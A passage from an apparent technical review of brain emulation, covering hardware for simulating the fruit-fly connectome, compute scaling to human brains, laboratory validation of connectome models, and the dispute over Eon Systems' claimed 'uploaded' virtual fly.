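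The difficulty on Loihi 2 was that its memory is divided among cores. Each core has 128 kilobytes for synapses, so the 1,440 cores on 12 chips have about 184 megabytes in total, several times the size of the fly's wiring diagram in compact form. But each core has to store all the incoming connections of its neurons, and it can't use memory from neighbouring cores. The average core holds just under 100 neurons. Most neurons have few enough inputs to fit easily, but one has 10,356, and some of the most heavily connected neurons would not fit on a core even if it held nothing else.

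Wang and colleagues first tried sending a single message to each core when a neuron fired and having the core pass it on to all the target neurons there. This reduced the number of messages, but every connection still needed its own entry in memory. The team had to limit each neuron to 4,096 inputs and adjust the weights to compensate, and the network filled 20 chips.

The second method groups each neuron's inputs by weight. Because the model is simple, spikes from two neurons that connect to the same target with the same weight have exactly the same effect, so the target's core can use one entry for both. The weights are whole numbers, and many are +1 or −1. Grouping reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165, and all the connections then fitted on 12 chips. The sending neuron has to send a separate message for every connection, but Loihi 2 handles small messages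 efficiently.

This works only because the weights never change. In a model that learned, two connections that started with the same weight could end up with different ones, so the core would need a separate entry for each. Adding plasticity could therefore greatly increase the memory required, even if it added almost no arithmetic.

The chip Ye used kept its connection table in separate memory, but the neurons' current states had to be on the chip itself, because moving them back and forth would have required 6.7 times the maximum speed of the link to that memory. At 41 bits per neuron, the states took up 6.83 million bits, but the chip had room for only 6.27 million.

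Of those 41 bits, 18 were for the voltage, 18 for the input and 5 for a counter that tracks the pause after a spike. Ye reduced the total to 24 by using codes that would otherwise never occur. During the pause, a neuron's voltage and input are fixed, so the chip only has to store the countdown. A neuron fires as soon as its voltage crosses the threshold, so no stored voltage is ever above it. Ye used some of the codes for voltages above the threshold to represent the countdown, and others to mark unusually large or small values, which the chip stores less precisely.

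The other problem was keeping track of spikes during the 1.8 milliseconds before they arrive. A simple program writes one record for every target as soon as a neuron fires, and one neuron in the male fly has 11,200 targets. Ye's chip writes a single record for the spike and looks up the targets when it is due. A neuron's pause after firing is longer than the delay, so it never has two spikes on the way at once. The records of pending spikes therefore need at most 1.27 megabytes, compared with 195 megabytes for the simple method. The chip also moves less than half as much data to and from external memory.

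This method also simplifies by assuming that a neuron's spikes reach all its targets after the same delay. If signals took longer to reach distant cells, the chip would need more records or a more complicated way of looking up targets.

### How precise the numbers need to be

Storing a neuron's state in 24 bits instead of 41 makes some values less precise. Ye tested the effect in software by giving both versions the same streams of images, each lasting 20 simulated seconds. With a stream of images of digits, only 42% of the spikes matched exactly.

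The overall activity was much more similar. Across four kinds of image stream, the correlation between the two versions' total activity, measured every 5 milliseconds, ranged from 0.990 to 0.9995, where 1 means they rose and fell in perfect step. The average firing rates of active neurons differed by only 0.07 to 0.23 spikes per second.

The mismatched spikes began with neurons whose voltage or input was outside the usual range. The 24-bit version rounds the state of these neurons more coarsely than the 41-bit version does, but for ordinary values the two make exactly the same calculations. A slightly different voltage can make a neuron fire a step earlier or later, which changes the input to other neurons and spreads the differences.

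Another 24-bit format kept the 5-bit counter but reduced the voltage to 10 bits and the input to 9, and it performed much worse. It lost 62.6% of the spikes, and its activity never had a correlation above 0.41 with the original's. One likely reason is that the voltage moves only about 1/200 of the way towards its target in each 0.1-millisecond step. If the smallest change the chip can store is larger than that movement, the voltage can get stuck. Shorter time steps, which are meant to make a simulation more accurate, may therefore require more precise numbers.

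For this kind of neuron, 13 bits for the voltage and 11 for the input are enough to preserve the overall activity, provided the number format handles extreme values sensibly. Zanichelli and colleagues assumed 32 bits for each of these quantities in their memory estimates. The Tokyo chip also uses only whole-number arithmetic. High precision is therefore unlikely to be the reason brain models need so much computing power and memory, at least when the neurons are this simple.

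It is harder to say what the 42% means for copying a brain. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's noise standard, many mismatched spikes might be harmless. But Ye compared two versions of a model with each other, not with recordings from a fly. Small timing differences could also matter more in a model that learned from the order in which neurons fired, because they would change its weights.

### The digit test

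Ye also used the digit images to check the chip's output. The program converts each 16-by-16-pixel image into signals for 3,335 visual neurons, and a separate program predicts the digit from the spikes of 554 neurons. The 24-bit and 41-bit versions gave the same answer for all 10,000 test images, and 86.91% of those answers were correct.

This is a useful test of the hardware, but it isn't evidence about fly behaviour. Flies don't read digits, and Ye trained only the final program, not the simulated nervous system, on 50,000 labelled images. The program assigns a weight to each of the 554 neurons and adds up a score for each digit. It can succeed as long as different digits produce different enough activity, even if that activity doesn't resemble a fly's.

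The unsuccessful 24-bit format lost most of the spikes and changed 987 of the answers, but it still got 87.82% right, slightly more than the accurate versions.

### Scaling from the fly to a human brain

The Tokyo chip provides a simple way to estimate the computing power for a human brain. The design uses 136 multipliers, each of which can do at most one multiplication per clock tick:

136 multipliers × 80 million ticks per second ≈ 10^10 multiplications per second

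This is the design's limit, and the chip does less. A human brain has about 516,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system. Scaling up by that factor gives 5 × 10^15 multiplications per second.

One can also scale by synapses, since human neurons tend to have more of them than fly neurons do. Januszewski and Jain give 125 million synapses for the male fly. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15, or 800,000 to 8 million times as many, which gives about 10^16 to 10^17 multiplications per second. This estimate is probably too high for a model of this kind, because the chip uses its multipliers to update neurons and needs only additions to deliver spikes.

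Both results fall within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synapses, and above the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thinks is more likely than not to be enough. Although the results come from a working machine, this agreement is only weak evidence for his estimate, because the range spans a factor of 10,000 and the two calculations are less independent than they seem.

The fly contributes very little to the extrapolation by neurons. The chip's workload depends on the number of fly neurons, and scaling up to a human brain divides by that number again, so it cancels out. One can get almost the same answer without a fly, a map or a chip:

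3 multiplications × 10,000 updates per second × 86 billion neurons ≈ 2.6 × 10^15 per second

The figure from the chip is about twice as high, mainly because its multipliers are idle while it delivers spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom could have done this calculation in 2008.

The answer depends on the choice of neuron model. Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that a fairly simple calculation can capture what a neuron does. The chip shows that a computer can run simple neurons efficiently, which was not in dispute. If the voltage in each branch of a human neuron matters, both figures could be too low, because more detailed models can need far more computation per neuron. The answer also depends on the time step. Wang and colleagues simulated the fly's brain with steps of 1 millisecond and found broadly similar firing rates in the sugar test. Using that step would reduce the figure of 5 × 10^15 to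 5 × 10^14.

The extrapolation also covers only a very simplified model of a human brain running at the speed of a real one. A faithful copy would need more hardware, and a machine that only had to match human abilities might need less.

We can learn more about memory from the two hardware projects. Wang and colleagues estimate that storing the weights of a human brain's 10^15 synapses would take about a petabyte. This implies one byte per synapse and doesn't include a record of which neurons each synapse connects. Keeping the male fly's neuron states outside the chip requires moving 17 gigabytes of data per second, which scales to 9 × 10^15 bytes per second for a human brain. The table shows how many high-end gaming cards would meet each requirement, with the arithmetic requirement scaled by neurons.

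| Requirement | Human-sized model | One gaming card | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5 × 10^15 operations per second | 8 × 10^13 | About 65 |
| Moving neuron states | 9 × 10^15 bytes per second | 10^12 | About 9,000 |
| Storing 10^14 weights | 100 terabytes | 24 gigabytes | About 4,200 |
| Storing 10^15 weights | 1,000 terabytes | 24 gigabytes | About 42,000 |

Engineers could reduce some of these numbers. Keeping the neuron states next to the arithmetic units, as both projects did, avoids most of the data movement in the second row, and storing each weight in fewer bits would save memory. But the table leaves out the spikes that cards working together would have to exchange. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits for models of mammal brains.

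## Laboratory tests of models built from wiring diagrams

The speed of a chip running a fly-sized model is relevant to the fly's brain only if the model behaves like that brain. Biologists can check this by stimulating or silencing a neuron in the model, doing the same to the matching neuron in a living animal, and comparing the results. Models of the fly have done well on tests of brief, automatic responses, while models of the worm have done much worse.

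Most of these tests rely on two techniques. In optogenetics, researchers genetically engineer an animal so that chosen neurons contain a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on or off with light. In calcium imaging, the neurons contain a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, so a microscope can record from thousands of cells at once. Calcium changes more slowly than voltage, so these recordings show roughly how active a neuron is but usually not its individual spikes.

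### Taste and grooming in the fly

Shiu and colleagues tested their model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, so the researchers could compare MN9's firing in the model with a visible movement in real flies.

The researchers first tested whether the wiring mattered. When they made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times per second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. However, they had chosen the model's one fitted number to make MN9 respond to sugar with the real wiring, which weakens this evidence.

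A stronger test used 106 neuron types from the fly's feeding region. The researchers activated each type in the model at 50 spikes per second and noted whether MN9 fired. They then used light to activate the same types in living flies, ten flies per type, and watched the proboscis.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

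The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. However, most types have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87%. A more informative measure is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm. The result also depended on how strongly the researchers stimulated the model, with five more false alarms at 200 spikes per second.

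Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions across all their experiments, and 91% matched what they saw in flies. Without the 106-type test, 84% matched.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt, attract flies to salt. In the model, activating these neurons made MN9 fire less. Activating them in living flies did stop many from extending the proboscis towards a weak sugar solution. The model also correctly predicted that activating Ir94e neurons would not block the response to a strong sugar solution, but that activating neurons that sense bitter tastes would.

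The researchers also predicted which neurons a fly needs to respond to water. They expected that silencing any one of six types would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis, and it did for five of them. They expected that silencing any one of five other types would make no difference, which was true for four.

Grooming was a more independent test because the researchers had fitted the model only to feeding. Touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae can make the fly clean its antennae, partly by activating a neuron called aBN1. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to aBN1, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. From the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it. In the model, only the first group activated it strongly, and calcium imaging in flies gave the same result. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. Silencing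 those three in the model let the second group activate aBN1, but the researchers had not yet tried this in flies.

The wrong predictions came mostly from two simplifications. First, the model has no background activity. A neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Second, the model has no neuropeptides. In the model, a neuron type called Usnea has no important role, but silencing it in real flies reduces feeding responses. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides had the same effect.

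Most of these predictions concern whether a neuron responds or whether a movement becomes more or less likely. Shiu and colleagues say that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and that it may reproduce precise timing poorly. The tests therefore support using the model to predict which neurons influence which others, but they are much weaker evidence that it reproduces a fly's activity from moment to moment.

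### Training a model to see motion

Timing is more important in vision. To detect which way an edge is moving, a circuit has to compare the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point a moment earlier, so some signals must take longer than others. A connectome doesn't record these delays.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used machine learning to find the neuron and synapse properties that the wiring diagram didn't provide. They combined maps of small parts of the fly's visual system into a circuit of 64 cell types and repeated it behind each of 721 facets of the eye. The model had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Like many real neurons in the early stages of fly vision, its neurons have continuously varying voltages and don't spike. Nearly all have a single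 compartment, but the researchers divided the huge CT1 neuron into one compartment per column of the visual system.

The model had 734 unknown numbers. About 130 set each cell type's response speed and resting voltage. The other 600 or so set the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected cell types. Without the connectome, the researchers would have had to estimate well over a million numbers.

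The researchers chose the 734 numbers by training the model to estimate how each part of the picture was moving in video clips. A second, smaller network produced the estimate from the activity of the model's neurons. It received that activity at only one instant, so it couldn't detect motion by itself, and the model fly circuit had to detect it. The training used no recordings of real neurons.

The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the ten that did best at the task with published results from 26 studies of real flies. For 32 cell types, biologists already knew whether the cell responds more strongly to light or to dark. The median prediction across the trained versions was right for all 32, and the single best version was right for 30. The models also correctly identified the fly's main motion detectors, called T4 and T5, each of which has four subtypes that respond to movement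 in different directions. The models made some mistakes, such as the best version predicting the opposite of how a cell type called Tm4 responds to brief flashes.

To see what the training and the wiring each contributed, the researchers also tested models that lacked some of the information.

| Information in the model | Predicts preference for light or dark | Predicts which cells detect direction | Predicts the direction they prefer |
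|---|---|---|---|
| All wiring data, with training | Well | Well | Well |
| All wiring data, random values for the unknowns | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| Which cells connect and whether they excite or inhibit, with training | Well | Well | Poorly |
| Only which cell types connect, with training | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |

The wiring diagram and the signs of the connections were enough to predict which cells prefer light and which prefer dark. Training added the response times and synaptic strengths that let the circuit detect direction. The number of synapses in each connection helped determine which direction each cell preferred.

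Differences between cell types also mattered. When Lappalainen and colleagues gave all the excitatory types the same constants, and did the same for the inhibitory types, the trained model did no better than one with random values. Shiu's model uses the same constants for every neuron, which works for feeding but would probably fail on Lappalainen's task. Giving each cell type its own constants adds almost nothing to the arithmetic needed to run a model, because multiplying by a different constant takes no longer, but finding those constants takes extra computation.

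Training doesn't always find the right answer. In some of the 50 versions, the cell type T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion or showed no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4%. A model can therefore do a task almost equally well with one of its main motion detectors responding to the wrong direction. In the downward group, two of the cell types that send signals to T4c also had their preferences for light and dark reversed. A single measurement of T4c in a living fly is enough to reject those versions and correct the predictions for the other two types.

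### When wiring determines activity

Two circuits with the same wiring diagram can do different things. Suppose a neuron receives one synapse from each of two others, and each incoming signal raises its voltage by one unit. If the neuron's firing threshold is 0.5 units, it responds when either input is active, but if the threshold is 1.5 units, it responds only when both are.

In a larger network, the activity r of neuron i is roughly:

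r_i = f(gain_i × (sum of w_ij × r_j over its inputs j) + bias_i)

Here f is a fixed rule that turns input into activity. The connectome provides estimates of the weights, w, but not the gain, which is how sensitive the neuron is to its input, or the bias, which makes the neuron easier or harder to activate.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many neurons researchers would have to record to make up for this. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", in place of a real brain. A second network, the "student", had the same wiring but unknown gains and biases. They adjusted these until the student matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring taken from real animals, one from a movement circuit in the fly larva and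 the other from the adult fly's compass, which tracks the direction the fly is facing.

After training on a small number of recorded neurons, the student predicted the others well above chance. A student without the wiring diagram could match the recorded neurons but not predict the rest. The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. If thousands of neurons mostly rise and fall together in ten patterns, recording a few dozen might be enough, but many more would be needed if the neurons acted more independently.

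This is encouraging for large brains, because nobody can record every neuron in one. But the student had important advantages over a neuroscientist's model of a real brain, because it used the same equations as the teacher and an error-free copy of the wiring.

Studies of the fly's compass circuit suggest how much such errors might matter. According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), an earlier spiking model of the circuit reproduced the fly's heading signal over a wide range of settings, so the model's exact constants may not matter much. But *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that differences between reconstructions of the circuit can be about as large as those between flies, and that these reconstruction differences break trained models of the circuit.

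The proportion of possible connections that exist also affects how well a wiring diagram predicts activity. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct their activity from the task and a list of which units were connected. The typical correlation between real and reconstructed activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When the reconstruction also used noisy estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly's brain is far sparser than any of these networks, which should make its activity easier to predict, but the networks were also much simpler than a brain.

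A wiring diagram constrains a network much less if researchers can choose the strength of every connection. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) kept the fly's connections but let training set the strength of each one separately, and taught the network to do sums such as 38 + 45. Flies don't do arithmetic, so good performance on a task isn't evidence that a trained model works like the animal.

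In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and found that networks trained on the same task could perform similarly but work very differently inside. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights more different. Training on a demanding task may therefore help researchers predict activity but not determine the true strength of each synapse.

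### The worm's unsuccessful emulations

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate because it has about 300 neurons and the oldest connectome. Researchers have tried for decades. In 2005 the Virtual *C. elegans* project simulated the control of movement, using machine learning to estimate values that nobody had measured. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, models everything from ion channels to muscles. It can produce basic crawling, but Zanichelli and colleagues say it does not yet reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour, which includes learning and finding its way by smell or temperature.

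BAAIWorm, published in 2024, models 136 neurons with many small compartments and 14 types of ion channel, and it can steer a simulated body towards food along a realistic zigzag path. Its designers compared five of the model neurons with electrical recordings from real ones and based the rest on similar cells. They also used an optimisation program to set the properties of the synapses so that the network's activity would resemble recordings. The model covers fewer than half the worm's neurons and essentially one behaviour.

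Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton directly tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the signals that travel through it (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They held 113 worms still under a microscope, activated one neuron with light every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 of those pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

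The wiring partly predicted which neurons affected each other. Directly connected neurons were more likely to do so, and the chance fell as the shortest route between two neurons grew longer. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some neurons responded strongly to others they were connected to only weakly or indirectly.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the researchers also ran a simulation that added up all of them. They compared the simulated and measured responses using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average. The R² was below 0. It improved when the researchers fitted the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements, but it was still poor, which suggests that some signals were travelling outside the wiring.

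To look for those signals, Randi and colleagues studied 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other chemicals that can drift beyond the synapse. The wiring predicted signals in the mutants somewhat better than in normal worms, though still poorly. Fifty-three pairs of neurons signalled to each other in normal worms but not in the mutants, and these signals travelled about as fast as the others. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it caused strong responses in three types of distant neurons. In the mutants, those responses were much weaker or absent.

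Neuropeptides can carry signals within seconds, as well as adjust a brain's general state over minutes or hours. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on anatomy, gene activity and chemical receptors to predict which neurons can communicate through them, and finds a dense network that reaches far beyond the synapses. Researchers have identified 461 matching pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides as of 2025.

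### Is the worm a fair test?

Defenders of connectome-based models can reply that the worm is unusual. Many of its neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on signals that travel outside synapses. Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which works well in an animal a millimetre long. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that such signals might be slower, weaker or more local in a mammal's much larger brain.

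The data have also been limited. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age, and individual neurons are hard to follow in a moving worm because its whole nervous system bends. One of the larger sets of recordings covers about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm. In addition, the worms in Randi's experiment were unhealthy. The added genes made them crawl at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their neurons may not have signalled normally.

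These are good reasons not to apply the worm result directly to other animals, but they do not show that a fly or a human would be easier to model. Flies also use neuropeptides, and Usnea shows that leaving them out can make a prediction wrong even in a simple feeding circuit. Better wiring data would still leave out signals that the wiring doesn't carry.

The worm and fly models also faced different tests. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether particular neurons would respond in circuits that biologists had already studied closely. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly one neuron would respond to another across most pairs in the head, including many with no known role in any behaviour. A fly model might do much worse on a test like Randi's, which nobody has run on a fly's whole brain, and a worm model might score fairly well if tested only on a few strong reflexes.

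A model of a small part of the worm's nervous system supports this. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a circuit of about 15 neurons that control forward and backward crawling, with input from more than 100 others. After the researchers used whole-brain recordings to set the model's unknown values, the model reproduced the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forward and reversing.

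### Forecasting the activity of whole brains

A broader test is to predict upcoming activity across a whole brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a contest to do this for the larval zebrafish. The researchers held a six-day-old fish's head still in a virtual-reality chamber and showed it nine kinds of visual scene over two hours. Its tail was free, and the scene moved in response when it tried to swim. A microscope recorded the activity of 71,721 neurons, most of the brain, about every 0.9 seconds.

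Programs in the contest predict the activity of every neuron for the next 30 seconds, using either the previous four frames or the previous 256 (about four minutes). The score is the average difference between predicted and measured activity. For comparison, the researchers also tested two simple methods. One predicts that each neuron will continue at its recent average, and the other repeats the neuron's usual response to whatever the fish is watching.

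Machine-learning programs beat the simple methods in most cases, but not always by much. When the programs had only four frames of data, only 53 of 120 runs beat the usual-response method at the end of the 30 seconds. Errors were often higher in the pallium, a region that probably helps with learning and memory. With four minutes of data, a program that predicted each neuron from its own past did about as well as programs that also used information from the other neurons.

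None of these programs used the fish's wiring, because proofreaders were still correcting the map of its brain when the benchmark came out. Once the map is ready, researchers can check whether adding it improves the forecasts. It is unclear how much improvement to expect, because the brain's activity is partly random and nobody knows how accurate even a perfect model could be.

Forecasts for the worm have similar limits. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Simeon and others combined recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, based on how quickly errors fell as data was added, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

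Researchers have compared models of the adult fly brain with recordings of entire brain regions. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network* describes BrainTrace, a 2026 project that built a spiking model with FlyWire's wiring. The project trained the model on the activity of regions in a resting fly and on how those regions vary together. A model could match regional averages like these while getting many individual neurons wrong.

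In mammals, researchers can test individual neurons but only part of the brain. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, built from wiring data and measurements of synapses and of how different cell types fire. The researchers trained the model on the responses of real neurons to brief views of moving stripes. It then reproduced typical responses for different cell types and also worked with new contrasts and natural scenes. Training took about 6.5 hours on a single graphics chip.

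### What these tests mean for hardware estimates

The fly experiments are good evidence that simple model neurons can reproduce some short, stereotyped responses. If such neurons could reproduce everything a human brain does, computing power near the lower end of the published estimates would probably be enough. But the fly experiments are weak evidence about how much computation takes place in dendrites, which is the biggest uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate for neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues could model most cells as single compartments because many neurons in the fly's visual system are so small that their voltage is nearly the same throughout. Human cortical neurons are much larger and have long, branching dendrites.

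Neither fly model can learn, and both lack the internal states that change behaviour over minutes or hours. In a real fly, hunger changes how sugar-sensing neurons respond, and thirst does the same for water-sensing neurons. Shiu's simulated fly would respond to sugar in the same way however much it had eaten. A copy of a particular fly would have to reproduce these changes and the effects of that fly's past experience, and no experiment has yet tested a connectome model on either.

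Adding neuropeptides would not necessarily take much more computing power. Suppose a model of the human brain tracked 100 chemicals at each of 86 billion neurons, updated each one ten times per second and used 10 FLOP per update. That would add about 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the 10^15 Carlsmith favours for the whole brain. It would not change the top of his range. These numbers are only illustrative, and faster signals or more complicated chemistry would take more computing power.

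Researchers mainly lack measurements of which chemicals each neuron releases, how far those chemicals spread and what they do to the cells they reach. An ordinary home computer has enough speed and memory to simulate the worm's 300 neurons, but no one has yet emulated the worm convincingly.

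## Simulated flies with bodies

Most laboratory tests of a brain model check one response at a time. A simulated body allows a broader test, because each movement changes what the animal senses next. But the body also needs software to move its joints, and that software can produce lifelike behaviour even when the brain model contributes little.

This problem led to a public dispute in March 2026, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself, and then ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

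### How Eon's fly worked

The company explained the design two days later in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu's leaky integrate-and-fire model of the FlyWire brain calculates how the other neurons respond.
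3. The program reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into commands. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Separate programs called controllers carry out the commands by moving the body, which changes what the fly senses.

The body is NeuroMechFly, an academic model with 87 joints. Its walking controller imitates the movements of real flies, so Eon's brain model didn't have to coordinate the six legs. The company compares this to driving a car, where you can predict a lot from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

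Eon set by hand how strongly each output neuron affected the body. It used only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from a fly's brain to its nerve cord. The program also fed activity from Lappalainen's visual model into the brain model, but Eon calls this activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

### Where the 91% came from

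Andregg doesn't give a source for the 91%, but it matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu's laboratory tests of a brain model without a body. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross attributed a figure of 95% to that earlier model in an announcement that Human Progress quotes. That figure matches the result of Shiu's test of 106 neuron types.

Neither figure measures how closely the virtual fly's behaviour resembles a real fly's. A model could get nearly all of Shiu's predictions about feeding and grooming right and still be unable to walk, fly or find food.

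Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering, so his view of the demonstration isn't independent, but he is more cautious than Andregg. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he says the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### The case for Eon's fly and the case against

Andregg argues that the result is impressive because the brain model contains little more than the wiring diagram and a simple rule for when neurons fire. He concludes that the wiring carries much of the information, which would make full emulation easier.

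This argument has some merit. A model this simple might have produced responses nothing like a fly's, which would have suggested that the missing chemistry was essential. But the evidence for the argument comes mainly from Shiu's laboratory tests, and adding a body that could already walk and groom didn't strengthen it much.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth publicly called the video misleading. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body's controllers can hide the brain model's mistakes by turning a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. The virtual world also presented one simple task at a time. A short program could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom when it was dusty, eat when it touched food and otherwise walk towards the food. Srinivas Turaga, a research group leader at the Janelia research campus, told The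 Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

The model also had no nerve cord, so it lacked the circuits that turn commands from a real fly's brain into leg movements, and the simulated fly couldn't form long-term memories. Andregg acknowledged the missing motor neurons and the lack of memory in his announcement.

Critics mainly objected that Eon used the word "uploaded" without publishing a validation. The Carboncopies Foundation says that an emulation's internal activity has to match the animal's, including when the animal isn't performing a task, and that an upload should carry an individual's memories. Eon's fly doesn't meet Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating an individual, or even their looser standard for emulating a species. Eon says in its technical post that the results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce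 everything a fly does.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx*, a paper that *eLife* later published with reviews. To show how misleading a walking simulated fly can be, they connected a simulated fly's body to a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs.

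The fly's body sent sensory signals to the worm network, and an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The researchers kept the worm network fixed and trained the artificial network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to get a higher score. Movements that resembled recordings of real flies scored higher. After training, the fly walked realistically.

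The system works roughly like this:

leg movements = D(B(sensory signals))

Here B is the brain model and D is the trained network that turns B's activity into movement. Training adjusts D until the movements look right. If B passes on enough information about the body's position, a flexible D can often produce good movements even when B models the wrong animal's brain. Realistic walking is therefore evidence that B and D work together, but not that B resembles a fly's brain. The trained program in Ye's digit test plays the same role as D.

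The experiment leaves open whether the worm's wiring mattered. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but they hadn't tested this, as the *eLife* reviewers pointed out. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm network may have supplied a rhythm that was useful for walking. The network might do worse at a task such as finding its way by sight. Even if the worm's rhythm helped, the result shows that a plainly wrong brain model can produce a good walk.

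The sphinx also differs from Eon's design. Eon set the links between brain and body by hand and used an existing walking controller, while Brunton and colleagues trained the link. In both cases, though, software outside the brain model controlled much of the walking.

One reviewer asked how the researchers would have known the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's connectome instead of a worm's. They would have needed to compare the model with other versions of it.

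### Testing whether the wiring matters

The most direct way to test whether a simulated fly's behaviour depends on its exact wiring is to shuffle the wiring and leave everything else the same. If the fly behaves just as well, the exact wiring isn't responsible. Researchers can also silence particular neurons and check whether the simulated fly loses the same abilities as a real one, or test behaviours they didn't use to build or train the model. To see whether the fly was responding to its surroundings at all, they can replay the movements from a successful run with its senses disconnected.

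John Minnick and colleagues ran several of these tests in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used the 2026 map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept all of Shiu's constants and trained nothing. Before putting the network in a body, they chose 15 pathways with known functions and wrote down what would count as success for each. Seven of the 15 met that standard and stopped working when the researchers shuffled the wiring.

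Some of the failures had clear explanations. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, failed to activate the jump muscle's motor neuron. In a real fly, gap junctions help carry that signal, and the map doesn't include them. When the researchers added a connection on each side to stand in for the gap junctions, the pathway worked.

They then put the network in NeuroMechFly and tested whether 20 simulated flies could find 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls. Flies with the real wiring reached 95% of the sources. Flies with shuffled wiring, in which every neuron kept the same number of connections, reached 18%. When the researchers replayed the successful flies' leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, with no sensory feedback, the flies reached 2%.

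In an arena with three odour sources, simulated flies with the mushroom body silenced reached none of them, although they could still walk and avoid walls. Flies with the same number of randomly chosen neurons silenced reached an average of 2.55 sources.

This looks like strong evidence that the fly's wiring was navigating. However, a rule that the researchers had written by hand controlled the turns towards or away from an odour. In simplified form:

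turn = valence × (odour on the left − odour on the right)

The network supplied the valence, a single number comparing the activity of mushroom-body neurons that promote approach with that of those that promote avoidance. The rule itself calculated where the odour was coming from.

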